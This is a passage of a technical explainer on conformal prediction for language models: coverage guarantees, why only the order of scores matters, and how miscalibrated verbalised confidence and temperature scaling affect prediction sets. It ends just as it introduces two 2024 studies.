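# Why conformal coverage depends on the order of confidence scores: coarse and miscalibrated confidence in language models

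## Prediction sets, nonconformity scores and coverage

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that turns a model's guess into a set of candidate answers and guarantees that such sets contain the correct answer at a rate the user chooses, such as 90%. It works with any model, including a bad one, and assumes almost nothing about the data. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2022) traces the method to Vladimir Vovk, Alexander Gammerman, Craig Saunders and Vladimir Vapnik, who developed it between 1996 and 1999. In 2002, Vovk and Gammerman, with Harris Papadopoulos and Kostas Proedrou, added the "split" version, which needs less computation and is now the usual one. Glenn Shafer coined the term "conformal predictor" in December 2003.

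Conformal prediction is a natural fit for language models, which can state a confidence in their answers, such as "95%", that may be badly off. Confidence is *calibrated* when it matches frequency, so that 80% of the answers given at 80% confidence are correct; otherwise it is *miscalibrated*. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (Terranova, Birch and Ross, 2026) compared four kinds of confidence across 23 open models of 1 to 32 billion parameters, on multiple-choice questions in seven languages. The percentages that models stated about themselves were the worst calibrated of the four. Confidence put into words or numbers could be too high, but it could also fall below 25% on questions with four options, where a random guess has a 25% chance of being right.

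A user who acts on a model's stated confidence of "95%" doesn't know how often such answers are wrong. A list of two or three answers that omits the correct one at a known rate would often be more useful, and conformal prediction can produce such a list without first recalibrating the model's confidence.

### Scores, sets and coverage

The method starts from a *nonconformity score*, a number s(x, y) for a question x and a candidate answer y. A higher score means that the answer is less plausible under the model. Almost any function can serve as the score. The simplest is 1 minus the confidence, so an answer with confidence 0.95 scores 0.05. Angelopoulos and Bates use this score for an image classifier, where the confidences are the classifier's estimated probabilities for each class.

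A *prediction set* consists of all the candidate answers whose score is at or below some threshold. *Coverage* is the probability that this set contains the correct answer. The user sets an *error level*, written $\alpha$ (alpha), which is the share of misses they are willing to accept, and the method promises

$$P(\text{the set contains the correct answer}) \ge 1-\alpha.$$

With $\alpha$ = 0.1, the target coverage is 90%. This probability is an average over questions and over the random sample of labelled questions the user collects.

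Coverage alone doesn't make a prediction set useful. A procedure that always returned every candidate answer would have 100% coverage, and one that returned every answer four times in five and an empty set the fifth time would have exactly 80%, but neither would help narrow down the answer. Usefulness also depends on the set's *size*, the number of answers in it. With a sensible score, the size is also informative because, as Angelopoulos and Bates point out, the sets grow when the model is uncertain or the input is hard.

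### The calibration set

The threshold comes from a *calibration set*, a collection of questions whose correct answers the user already knows. Despite the name, this set has nothing to do with whether the model's confidence is calibrated, so a user can have a good calibration set and badly miscalibrated confidence. Conformal prediction is easy to confuse with post-hoc calibration because both use held-out labelled data. The survey *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the two. Post-hoc calibration rescales an existing confidence to match observed accuracy, and the result is still a single number per answer. Conformal prediction leaves the confidence unchanged, uses the labelled questions to find a threshold, and returns a set of answers.

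The n labelled questions and the new question, each paired with its correct answer, must be *exchangeable*, meaning that reordering them does not change their joint distribution. Independent draws from one source are exchangeable. Random draws without replacement from a finite pool are too, for example when a user shuffles a file of exam questions and takes the first few hundred for calibration.

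Exchangeable items need not be independent. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, give an example with two items that can each be 0 or 1. The pairs (0,1) and (1,0) have probability 3/8 each, and (0,0) and (1,1) have probability 1/8 each. The items are dependent, since once the first is known, the second has the opposite value with probability 3/4. They are still exchangeable because swapping them leaves their joint distribution unchanged.

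There are several ways to lose exchangeability in practice:

- The new questions come from somewhere else. A threshold fixed on pub trivia carries no guarantee for tax law.
- The model saw the calibration questions in training but not the new ones. Models tend to do better on data they were fitted to, so the calibration scores come out too low, and so does the threshold. Angelopoulos and colleagues describe this problem for fitted models in general. For a language model trained on much of the public internet, an old public benchmark is a risky calibration set.
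- The user tunes on the calibration set. Suppose someone tries two prompts, keeps the one that makes fewer errors on the labelled questions, and then computes the threshold from those same questions. The choice has favoured the labelled questions over the new one, and the guarantee no longer applies.

Split conformal prediction is called "split" because it uses separate data to fit the model and to set the threshold. The older "full" version refits the model once for every candidate answer to each new question, each time adding the question and that candidate to the training data. This is impractical for a large language model. The split version keeps the model fixed, so a user who had no part in training it can still run the procedure.

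### Split conformal prediction, step by step

1. Fix the model, the prompt, the nonconformity score and the error level $\alpha$.
2. Take n labelled questions and compute the score of the *correct* answer to each. The wrong answers play no part here.
3. Sort these n scores from lowest to highest.
4. Compute $k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$, where the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number. The k-th smallest score is the threshold.
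5. For a new question, score every candidate answer and include each one that scores at or below the threshold.

If k is larger than n, there is no k-th smallest score, so by convention the threshold is infinite and the prediction set includes every answer. This happens when the calibration set is too small for the coverage the user wants. A target of 80% needs at least 4 labelled questions, 90% needs 9, 95% needs 19 and 99% needs 99. Angelopoulos and Bates suggest using a moderate number, such as 500.

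If the data are exchangeable, the sets from step 5 contain the correct answer with probability at least $1-\alpha$. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove this for any model and any score fixed in advance, using the rank of the new correct answer's score among the others.

### A worked example

Suppose a user has nine labelled questions. For each, the user takes the model's confidence in the correct answer and subtracts it from 1. The sorted scores are

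0.02, 0.05, 0.08, 0.11, 0.19, 0.24, 0.33, 0.41, 0.72.

The model assigned the correct answer a confidence of 0.98 on the first question and only 0.28 on the last. The user accepts a miss rate of one in five, so $\alpha$ = 0.2 and k is 10 × 0.8 = 8. The threshold is the eighth smallest score, 0.41.

Now a new question arrives with four candidate answers. The user asks the model about each answer separately.

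| Answer | Stated confidence | Score | In the set? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.30 | yes |
| B | 0.62 | 0.38 | yes |
| C | 0.55 | 0.45 | no |
| D | 0.10 | 0.90 | no |

The prediction set is {A, B}. Answer C misses the cut by 0.04.

The four confidences add up to 1.97. If only one answer can be correct, they cannot be valid probabilities, and a user who read them that way would be misled. But none of the five steps requires them to be probabilities.

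The 80% describes the procedure as a whole, so it does not mean there is an 80% chance that the answer to this particular question is A or B.

Changing the error level moves the threshold along the same nine scores:

| Error level | Target coverage | k | Threshold | Prediction set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 5 | 0.19 | empty |
| 0.3 | 70% | 7 | 0.33 | {A} |
| 0.2 | 80% | 8 | 0.41 | {A, B} |
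| 0.1 | 90% | 9 | 0.72 | {A, B, C} |
| 0.05 | 95% | 10 | none | {A, B, C, D} |

The empty set in the first row is a valid result. A user who tolerates missing the correct answer half the time gets a strict threshold, and the model's confidence in every answer to this question falls below it.

The last row shows why the formula uses n + 1 instead of n. Ninety-five percent of nine is 8.55, which rounds up to 9, so using n would set the threshold at the ninth score, 0.72. If no two scores are equal, the correct answer to a new question is as likely as any of the other nine to have the highest score of the ten. Its score would therefore be above 0.72 one time in ten on average, but 95% coverage allows only one miss in twenty. With nine labelled questions, the only way to guarantee 95% coverage is to include every possible answer.

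The threshold of 0.41 covers eight of the nine calibration scores, or 89%, although the target is 80%. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that split conformal prediction amounts to picking the smallest threshold that covers a share $(1-\alpha)(1+1/n)$ of the calibration set. The same correction makes this share slightly larger than the target, to allow for the small sample. With 500 labelled questions, the required share would be 80.16%, almost the same as the target.

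### What a language model can supply

To run this on a language model, the user needs some number for each candidate answer. There are three common sources.

The first is *token probabilities*. A language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and computes a probability for every possible next token. For multiple-choice questions, Terranova and colleagues took the probabilities of the letters A to D and rescaled them to add up to one. For free text, *Conformal Feedback Alignment* (2026) gives the negative log-likelihood of the whole output as a score, which is large when the model assigns the text a low probability. Token probabilities were the best calibrated signal in the multiple-choice experiments of Terranova and colleagues, but in a smaller check on free text they did worse than confidence inferred from hedging phrases. This is probably because a sentence's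 probability depends partly on how fluent it is, and a false sentence can be very fluent.

*Stated confidence* is the number a model gives when asked how confident it is. It takes almost no effort to obtain. Step 5 requires a score for every candidate, not just the model's preferred answer, so the user in the example asked four times.

Another measure of confidence is *agreement among repeated samples*. The user asks the model the same question several times, with some randomness in the output, and calculates each answer's *answer frequency*, the share of samples that give that answer. Terranova and colleagues drew ten samples per question. The computation required grows in proportion to the number of samples.

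A *black-box model* is one whose users can read its outputs but not its internal token probabilities. Stated confidence and repeated samples are still available because, as Lin and colleagues note, both need only the model's text.

Many of the strongest commercial models are now black boxes in this sense, or close to it. *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude has never returned token probabilities, that Google's Gemini returned them at version 2.5 Pro but stopped from 3.0 Pro, and that OpenAI cut the number of alternative tokens its GPT models report at each position from 20 to 5. *Measuring in-context algorithmic reasoning in language models against an exact Bayes-optimal reference* (2026) found in August 2026 that OpenAI was the only laboratory still returning token probabilities for its newest models, and from the GPT-5.1 line onward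 only with reasoning switched off. Even that access seems to be disappearing. In October, *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (2026) reported that requests for the token probabilities of a frontier model called Astra produced an error.

That leaves most users of these models with the two text-based signals. A score built from either one is *coarse*, which means it takes few distinct values and many answers share the same one. Ten samples allow only eleven possible answer frequencies, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. Stated percentages could be finer, but Terranova and colleagues saw models favour multiples of five, and Lin and colleagues describe the typical stated confidence as high and rounded. Scores built from these signals are often miscalibrated as well.

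## Why coverage depends on the order of scores and not their values

Coarse or badly calibrated confidence does not break the coverage guarantee, because the proof depends only on the order of the scores.

### The proof

The correct answers to the n labelled questions have scores $S_1, \dots, S_n$, and the correct answer to the new question has score $S_{n+1}$. The user doesn't know $S_{n+1}$, but the prediction set contains the correct answer exactly when $S_{n+1}$ is at or below the threshold. As before, the threshold is the k-th smallest calibration score, with $k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$. If $k > n$, coverage is certain, so the remaining case is $k \le n$.

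1. The n + 1 scores are exchangeable. The questions, paired with their correct answers, are exchangeable, and the user scores them all by the same rule, so reordering the questions only reorders the scores.
2. Sort all n + 1 scores from lowest to highest, and break any ties at random. The new score is equally likely to land in each of the n + 1 positions.
3. It therefore lands in one of the first k positions with probability k/(n + 1).
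4. When it does, at most k − 1 calibration scores come before it. The k-th smallest calibration score comes after it and is at least as large. The new score is then at or below the threshold, and the set contains the correct answer.
5. Coverage is therefore at least k/(n + 1). Since k is (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up, this is at least 1 − α.

Step 2 is the main step of the proof. Shafer and Vovk (2008) illustrate it in *A Tutorial on Conformal Prediction* with a bag of tiles. Joe observes five values in sequence, writes each on a tile, shakes the tiles in a bag and hands the bag to Bill. Bill finds a 3, two 4s and two 7s. If the values are exchangeable, the chance that the last one Joe observed was a 4 is 2/5, the same as if Bill had drawn a tile blindly. In the proof, the tiles carry scores, and the new question's score is equally likely to be on any of them.

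Without random tie-breaking, the positions would not be uniform. Kuchibhotla (2020), in *Exchangeability, Conformal Prediction, and Rank Tests*, gives the example of 100 coin flips recorded as zeros and ones. If equal values share a rank, the distribution of the ranks depends on how biased the coin is. Kuchibhotla adds a tiny random number to each value, which makes every ordering equally likely whatever the values' distribution. In the five steps above, random tie-breaking is needed only for the proof, so a user who runs split conformal prediction as described earlier can leave ties alone and still have the lower bound.

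So the position of the new score has a known distribution even though the distributions of the questions and scores are unknown. Statisticians call such a quantity a pivot. *Conformal Prediction = Bayes?* (2025) describes conformal prediction as inverting this pivot, which means keeping the answers that would not put the new score in an extreme position.

If no two scores are equal, there is also an upper bound. A new score that lands after position k has at least k calibration scores below it, so it is above the threshold and the set misses. Coverage is then exactly k/(n + 1), and because rounding up adds less than 1 to k,

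$$1-\alpha \;\le\; \frac{k}{n+1} \;<\; 1-\alpha+\frac{1}{n+1}.$$

With nine labelled questions and α = 0.2, k is 8 and coverage is exactly 80%. With α = 0.25, k is still 8, so coverage is 80% against a target of 75%. With 500 labelled questions and α = 0.1, k is 451 and coverage is 90.02% against a target of 90%. Unless there are ties, coverage cannot exceed the target by more than these amounts in these cases, however bad the score is.

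The five steps never take an average, measure the gap between two scores, or treat a confidence as a probability. When there are no ties, this lets Angelopoulos and colleagues simplify later proofs by assuming, without loss of generality, that the scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

### Changing the scale

A *strictly increasing transformation* preserves the order of scores and creates no ties. If we apply such a transformation, g, to every score, the calibration scores stay in the same order, so the threshold changes from q to g(q). A candidate with score s is in the new prediction set when g(s) ≤ g(q), which happens exactly when s ≤ q, so every prediction set stays the same. *A Post-Processing Conformal Prediction Approach for Conditional Coverage via Pivotal Scores* (2026) proves this in essentially the same way.

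The nine-question example makes this easy to check. Squaring the calibration scores gives

0.0004, 0.0025, 0.0064, 0.0121, 0.0361, 0.0576, 0.1089, 0.1681, 0.5184.

At α = 0.2 the threshold is again the eighth calibration score, now 0.1681. The last column below keeps only the order of the scores. It replaces each of the nine calibration scores and the four candidates' scores with its rank among all thirteen.

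| | Score | Squared score | Place among the 13 | In the set? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 0.41 | 0.1681 | 10 | |
| A | 0.30 | 0.0900 | 7 | yes |
| B | 0.38 | 0.1444 | 9 | yes |
| C | 0.45 | 0.2025 | 11 | no |
| D | 0.90 | 0.8100 | 13 | no |

Shafer and Vovk made the same point in 2008, also with squaring as the example. Their scores often measure the distance between a predicted number and the actual one, and using the squared error instead of the absolute error makes no difference. Using the median instead of the average as the prediction can make a difference, because it can change which cases look strangest. They conclude that the choice of distance is relatively unimportant and that the important choice is the method that produces the prediction.

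Several scores that look different in the literature therefore give identical prediction sets. If p is the model's probability for an answer, then 1 − p, −p and −log p all put the answers in the same order.

The transformation must be increasing over the range of the scores. Squaring preserves the order of 1 − p, which is never negative, but reverses the order of −p, since −0.9 becomes 0.81 and −0.1 becomes 0.01.

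### Comparisons instead of scores

If only the order matters, a user could do without numerical scores, provided there is some way to tell which of two question-answer pairs is more plausible. Angelopoulos and colleagues give an equivalent form of the procedure that needs only these comparisons. For each candidate answer, the user counts the calibration scores at least as high as its own, adds 1 and divides by n + 1. The candidate belongs in the set if the result is greater than α. In the example, three calibration scores are at least as high as A's, which gives 4/10. B gets 3/10, C gets 2/10 and D gets 1/10. With α = 0.2, the set is {A, B}, as before.

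Hanselle, Javanmardi and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction without Nonconformity Scores*, build a method on this. Their training data consist of judgements that one input with its label fits better than another input with its label. People often find such comparisons easier than putting a number on a probability. A neural network learns a hidden value u for each pair by means of the Bradley-Terry model, a standard model of contests, in which the probability that pair i beats pair j is

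$$\frac{e^{u_i}}{e^{u_i}+e^{u_j}}.$$

The learned values then determine all the comparisons that the counting procedure needs. Training can also use ordinary labelled data. An example with k possible labels becomes k − 1 comparisons, each with the correct label ranked above a wrong one.

The title slightly overstates the method, since u is in effect a score. Hanselle and colleagues prove coverage a little more generally, for any comparison rule that can compare every two pairs, is transitive (if a beats b and b beats c, then a beats c) and meets a technical continuity condition. Gérard Debreu proved in 1954 that any such rule can be represented by a numerical function, and the usual proof applies to that function. They leave open whether coverage holds when the comparisons form a cycle. This could matter to anyone who has a language model judge pairs of answers directly, because such judgements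 need not be transitive.

They tested the method on seven small tabular datasets, with ten random splits of each. The baseline was an ordinary classifier with the same network architecture, scored by 1 minus its probability. These are the averages at a target of 90%:

| Dataset (classes) | Classifier: coverage | Classifier: set size | Comparisons: coverage | Comparisons: set size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
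| breast-w (2) | 91.4% | 0.93 | 91.5% | 0.93 |
| credit-g (2) | 90.6% | 1.42 | 90.6% | 1.43 |
| PhishingWebsites (2) | 89.9% | 0.91 | 90.0% | 0.91 |
| iris (3) | 88.8% | 0.91 | 85.7% | 0.88 |
| wine (3) | 91.5% | 0.92 | 90.7% | 0.91 |
| vehicle (4) | 90.8% | 2.07 | 90.0% | 2.13 |
| dermatology (6) | 91.9% | 0.93 | 92.5% | 0.93 |

The two methods are close to interchangeable here. The low figure of 85.7% on iris is probably noise, because that dataset has only 150 flowers, each split tested about 30 of them, and coverage varied between splits with a standard deviation of 11 percentage points. The methods should nearly match on the two-class datasets, because their training objectives coincide there. At a target of 98%, every method returned all three classes every time on iris and wine, because the small-sample rule requires 49 labelled examples for that target and these datasets left only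 30 to 36 for calibration.

In a synthetic three-class problem, Hanselle and colleagues trained a classifier on 10 to 150 labelled examples and gave their own method the same examples plus 100 comparisons. The comparison method produced smaller sets when labels were scarce, but this advantage faded as labels were added. The method still needed a labelled calibration set. None of these experiments involved a language model, so they are stronger evidence for the mathematical point than for how well comparisons would work with one.

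### An order, but not a correct one

The prediction sets depend only on the order of the scores, but the coverage guarantee holds even if that order is a poor one, because the proof doesn't assume that plausible answers score lower than implausible ones. As Kuchibhotla remarks, validity requires no specific property of the function that produces the scores.

In the extreme case, a user ignores the model and gives each answer a random score between 0 and 1. With a few hundred labelled questions and α = 0.1, the threshold is near 0.9. Each of four options, right or wrong, then has about a 90% chance of being in the set, so coverage meets the 90% target, but the average set has 3.6 answers. About 66% of the sets contain all four options, and another 29% contain three. Angelopoulos and Bates describe the result as a random sample of the labels, just large enough to reach the coverage target.

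A reversed score is valid too. Suppose the user forgets to subtract the confidence from 1, so that confident answers get high scores. The nine calibration scores are now the confidences, from 0.28 to 0.98, and at α = 0.2 the threshold is the eighth smallest, 0.95. All four candidates in the example are below it, so the set is {A, B, C, D}. The set excludes an answer only when the model gives it more than 95% confidence. On an easy question, where the model gives the correct answer 99% confidence, the set consists of the three wrong answers. Coverage is still 80% on average, because the correct answer's confidence exceeds the threshold one time in five.

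The cost of a bad order is in the size of the sets. For questions with four options and one correct answer, a target of 90%, no ties and a large calibration set, the possibilities range as follows:

| Order of the scores | Correct answer in the set | Each wrong answer in the set | Average set size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every correct answer below every wrong one | 90% | 0% | 0.9 |
| Random | 90% | 90% | 3.6 |
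| Every wrong answer below every correct one | 90% | 100% | 3.9 |

The average set size of 0.9 means one set in ten is empty. A user with a score this good could ask for much higher coverage while barely increasing the average set size.

Kuchibhotla gives a milder example from numerical prediction. If the data follow a normal distribution with mean 1, a user who scores values by their distance from 0 gets a valid interval, but it is about 1.34 times as long as the best one. Shafer and Vovk call a prediction region *valid* if it contains the truth at the promised rate and *efficient* if it is small.

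Su, Luo and colleagues (2024) write in *API Is Enough* that conformal prediction "depends on the ranking of the nonconformity measures rather than their actual values", and cite Shafer and Vovk. This is right about prediction sets, and it is a fair reason not to insist on accurate probabilities. They then use answer frequency as a stand-in for the ranking by probability, and give evidence that answers a model repeats more often also tend to have higher probability. Coverage does not depend on this evidence. If frequency and probability were unrelated, the sets would still reach their coverage target, but there would be less reason to expect small sets.

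### Which order matters

Split conformal prediction never compares two answers to the same question, although the word "ranking" suggests that it does. It compares each candidate's score with a threshold, which is the score of the correct answer to some other question. In the example, the threshold of 0.41 comes from a labelled question on which the model had 59% confidence in the correct answer. C is excluded because the model has only 55% confidence in it, regardless of whether the model has more confidence in A and B.

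Coverage depends only on how the score of the correct answer to the new question compares with the scores of the correct answers to the labelled questions. Set size depends on how the wrong answers to the new question score against those same correct answers. The order of scores within a question determines which candidates enter the set first as the threshold rises, but not how many enter.

A user could keep only the order of answers within each question by giving the answer with the highest confidence a score of 1, the next a score of 2, and so on. The threshold is then a whole number. If it is 2, every question gets the model's top two answers, whether the model's confidence in the first was high or low. The coverage guarantee still holds, but the size of the set no longer indicates which questions are hard.

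Rescaling confidences so that they add up to 1 for each question is not a single increasing transformation of all the scores, because the divisor differs from question to question. The four confidences in the example add up to 1.97. To keep the arithmetic short, suppose that those for each of the nine labelled questions already added up to 1, although this is unlikely. Rescaling then leaves the threshold at 0.41, while A's confidence falls from 0.70 to 0.36 and its score rises from 0.30 to 0.64. The set shrinks from {A, B} to nothing, although the order A, B, C, D hasn't changed. Either version is valid if the user applies it to all the questions. Which version gives smaller sets depends on which compares answers across questions better, and a user would have to test that.

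The same issue arises in the experiments of Hanselle and colleagues on tabular data, where every training comparison was between labels for the same input. Adding a constant to every output for one input would leave those comparisons unchanged, so the training objective did not directly constrain how outputs compare across inputs. This did not threaten coverage, but it could have made the sets much larger. The results suggest that it did little harm on these datasets, although the comparison method's sets were slightly larger than the classifier's on the vehicle dataset. Su and colleagues make a related distinction for language models between answers that tie within one prompt and those that tie across prompts.

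### What the proof requires

An accurate model, calibrated confidence and a large sample are all unnecessary for the lower bound. The proof does need the following:

- The labelled questions and the new one, with their correct answers, are exchangeable. Step 1 fails otherwise.
- The user scores calibration questions and new questions in the same way. That means the same model version, prompt, sampling settings and number of samples. It is easy to get this wrong by accident. A user might ask for the model's confidence in the correct answer alone during calibration, and then show it all four options when a new question arrives. A provider might also update the model in between.
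- Any randomness in the score works the same way for both. The score itself need not be deterministic. *Provably Robust Conformal Prediction with Improved Efficiency* (2024) averages a score over several randomly perturbed copies of each input, and proves that coverage holds because the noise for calibration and test inputs comes independently from the same distribution. The same reasoning covers confidence from repeated samples of a language model.
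- The user settles on the score without looking at the calibration labels. Training the score on other labelled data is fine. According to Angelopoulos and colleagues, those data need not even be independent of the calibration set, as long as the calibration questions and the new one remain exchangeable once the training data are given. Shuffling one pool of questions and dividing it into training, calibration and test questions is enough.
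- The correct answer to the new question has a score. With multiple-choice questions it always does, but in free text the model may never produce the correct answer, and then the user has no candidate to compare with the threshold.

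## What miscalibrated confidence changes and what it leaves alone

A simpler method than conformal prediction can also turn confidence into a set of answers. It needs accurate probabilities but no labelled questions. The user adds candidate answers to the set, from most to least probable, until their probabilities add up to at least 90%. If a model gives four answers probabilities of 0.70, 0.22, 0.05 and 0.03, the set contains the first two, which add up to 0.92.

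This is safe if the probabilities are *fully calibrated*. Among the questions on which the model gives those four probabilities, the top answer must be correct 70% of the time, the runner-up 22% of the time, and so on. The first two answers then include the correct one on 92% of these questions. The same reasoning applies to every other list of probabilities, so overall coverage is at least 90%.

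Calibration in the usual sense is weaker than this. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) mainly studies *confidence calibration*, which concerns only the model's top answer. A model can be calibrated in this sense and still misstate how often a set of answers includes the correct one. Suppose a model gives three answers confidences of 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10 on every question, and they are correct 60%, 10% and 30% of the time. Its confidence in the top answer is perfectly calibrated, but the first two answers, with a stated total of 90%, include the correct one on only 70% of questions.

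Plain overconfidence causes the same failure. If a model gives its top answer 95% confidence on every question and is right 70% of the time, every set contains one answer and coverage is 70%. The user gets no warning, because the method never uses a known correct answer.

Experiments by Nakkiran and colleagues suggest that this is a real danger with the models most people use. They sampled many answers to each question, grouped the answers by meaning, and took the share of the largest group as the model's confidence. They tested models from four families, with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters. Base models, which have only learned to predict text, were reliably well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence. Instruction tuning with reinforcement learning broke this calibration, and so did letting the model reason step by step before answering. A typical chatbot has been tuned this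 way and often reasons before it answers.

Conformal prediction can fix the method without correcting the model's probabilities. The user still adds up the answers' probabilities, starting with the most likely answer, but uses labelled questions to decide where to stop. If the model is overconfident, the user might have to continue to a stated total of 99% before the sets contain the correct answer on 90% of the labelled questions. The user then uses 99% as the threshold on new questions, even though it overstates how often the sets contain the correct answer.

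### Distortions that matter and distortions that don't

How miscalibration affects conformal prediction sets depends on whether it distorts confidence in the same way for every question. If a model's confidence is 95% whenever 75% would be accurate, 85% whenever 60% would be, and so on by one strictly increasing rule, every prediction set is the same as it would be with accurate confidence, as shown earlier.

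A distortion that differs between questions can change the order of the scores. The prediction sets may then become larger or smaller, but average coverage still reaches the target.

The distortion in real models' confidence differs between questions. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) measured how strongly the stated confidence of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model needed correcting. The confidence needed almost no correction on ARC, a set of school science questions, but a great deal on TruthfulQA, which is built around common misconceptions.

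### Temperature scaling

The usual way to recalibrate a classifier is *temperature scaling*. The user raises every probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and divides by the total so that the results add up to 1 again:

$$p_i' = \frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}.$$

A temperature T above 1 brings the probabilities closer together, and a T below 1 concentrates them on the most likely answers. The user picks the T that best matches confidence to accuracy on some labelled questions. Image classifiers tend to be overconfident, so T is usually above 1 for them.

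Temperature scaling never changes the order of the answers to a single question. It can change how they compare with the answers to other questions, as in these two cases, where the correct answer comes first:

| Probabilities | Correct answer at T = 1 | Correct answer at T = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60, 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| 0.55, 0.15, 0.15, 0.15 | 0.55 | 0.82 |

At T = 0.5 the power 1/T is 2, so the user squares each probability. Squaring keeps the top answers in order, at 0.36 for the first question and 0.3025 for the second. The user then divides by the totals, 0.52 and 0.37, which gives about 0.69 and 0.82 and reverses the order. The first total is larger because the runner-up's 0.40 squares to 0.16, while the squares of the second question's three 0.15 answers add up to only 0.0675.

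This is enough to change a prediction set. If the score is 1 minus the probability, and the two-answer question is the labelled question that determines the threshold, then the threshold at T = 1 is 0.40. The leading answer to the four-answer question scores 0.45, so that question's prediction set is empty. At T = 0.5 the threshold is 0.31 and the leading answer scores 0.18, so the set contains it.

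The flip is impossible if every question has exactly two answers. With probabilities p and 1 − p, the formula becomes

$$p' = \frac{1}{1+\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^{1/T}}.$$

On true-or-false questions, the rescaled probability depends only on the original probability p and the temperature T. Temperature scaling therefore applies the same strictly increasing function to every probability, which leaves every prediction set unchanged. With three or more answers, the rescaled probability also depends on how the remaining probability is divided among the other answers, which differs from question to question.

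In practice the reordering has made little difference to the size of sets built from 1 minus the probability, a score usually called LAC, for "least ambiguous classifier". Dabah and Tirer (2024), in *On Temperature Scaling and Conformal Prediction of Deep Classifiers*, measured the average size of LAC sets before and after temperature calibration for six pairings of an image dataset with a model, and the largest change was from 2.13 labels to 2.06. Xi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Does confidence calibration improve conformal prediction?*, found small changes in both directions for three models, such as from 2.23 to 2.34 and from 1.88 to 1.83.

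LAC can still benefit from accurate probabilities. If they are exactly right, no other score gives smaller sets on average for the same coverage. Each answer included makes a set larger by one and adds that answer's probability to the coverage. The sets are therefore smallest at 90% coverage when the most probable answers are included first, whichever questions they belong to, and a single threshold on the probability does this. Consistent with that, Xi and colleagues found that LAC sets were usually smallest at temperatures near 1 and grew when they sharpened the probabilities a lot.

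### The same distortion on both sides

Temperature scaling preserves coverage only if the user applies the same temperature to the labelled questions and the new ones. The same condition applies even to otherwise harmless distortions. In the nine-question example, squaring every score did not change the set {A, B}. Squaring only the calibration scores would lower the threshold from 0.41 to 0.17, and the set would become empty because answers A and B would still score 0.30 and 0.38, above the new threshold.

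Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026), in *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, measured the loss of coverage on eight small language models. They varied the temperature and the *quantization* (storing a model's weights at lower precision to save memory). In one experiment on MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice benchmark, the models answered new questions with 4-bit weights and a temperature of 0.5, using the LAC score and a 90% coverage target. The questions and the trained models were the same throughout. When the models answered the labelled questions in the same configuration as the new ones, coverage averaged 90.2%. When they answered the labelled questions in one of eleven other configurations, coverage averaged 63.9% and fell to 50.8% in the worst case.

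Most of the failures occurred at low temperatures, probably because a sharpened model gives the correct answer almost no probability when it gets a question wrong. That answer's score is then higher than almost any score from a softer configuration, so it exceeds the threshold. The size of the effect varied widely between models and datasets, and some mismatches raised coverage above the target.

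If a user can't know which configuration will be running, Doula and Mühlhäuser suggest computing a threshold for each candidate configuration and using the largest. This guarantees the target coverage under all of those configurations, but makes the prediction sets larger.

### Adaptive prediction sets

Temperature has a much bigger effect on *adaptive prediction sets* (APS), which Yaniv Romano, Matteo Sesia and Emmanuel Candès introduced in 2020. An answer's score is its own probability plus those of all the answers ranked above it. If the probabilities are 0.88, 0.06, 0.04 and 0.02, the scores are 0.88, 0.94, 0.98 and 1.00. APS is the add-up-to-90% method from the start of the section, with a threshold learned from labelled questions instead of fixed at 0.90.

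The standard version counts only a random fraction of the answer's own probability, with the fraction drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The top answer above would then score somewhere between 0 and 0.88, and the runner-up between 0.88 and 0.94. If the probabilities are right, the correct answer's score falls in each interval with a probability equal to the interval's length. That score is therefore equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, on easy and hard questions alike. A threshold of 0.90 would then give 90% coverage on every kind of question, not just on average. LAC isn't designed to do this, and its coverage tends to be less even across kinds of question.

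Adaptive prediction sets (APS) depend on the sizes of the probabilities, including the tiny ones. An image classifier with 1,000 classes may spread a few percent of probability over hundreds of implausible labels, and APS can include dozens of them before the summed probability reaches the threshold. Regularized adaptive prediction sets (RAPS) add a penalty for answers far down the ranking to keep these labels out.

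A small example shows how softening can enlarge an APS set. To keep it simple, count each answer's whole probability. Suppose the threshold comes from a hard labelled question with probabilities 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, where the third answer is correct. The new question is the easy one above. Now apply a temperature of 2, which means taking square roots and rescaling:

| | Score at T = 1 | Score at T = 2 |
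|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| First answer | 0.88 | 0.62 |
| Second answer | 0.94 | 0.78 |
| Third answer | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Fourth answer | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Prediction set | first answer | first and second |

Dabah and Tirer prove that raising the temperature lowers the sum for every answer except the last, unless all the probabilities are equal, and so lowers the threshold too. The size of the set depends on whether the sums or the threshold falls further. In the example, the second answer's sum falls by 0.16 and the threshold by only 0.06, because raising the temperature has less effect on probabilities that are already spread out. They argue that this is typical because, with a 90% target, the threshold comes from a fairly hard question. Their proof of this part covers only small changes under simplifying assumptions, so the pattern is plausible but may have exceptions.

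### When better calibration makes sets larger

Researchers commonly applied temperature scaling before APS or RAPS, assuming that better probabilities would give better sets. Two groups tested this in 2024, and both found that scaling made the sets larger.

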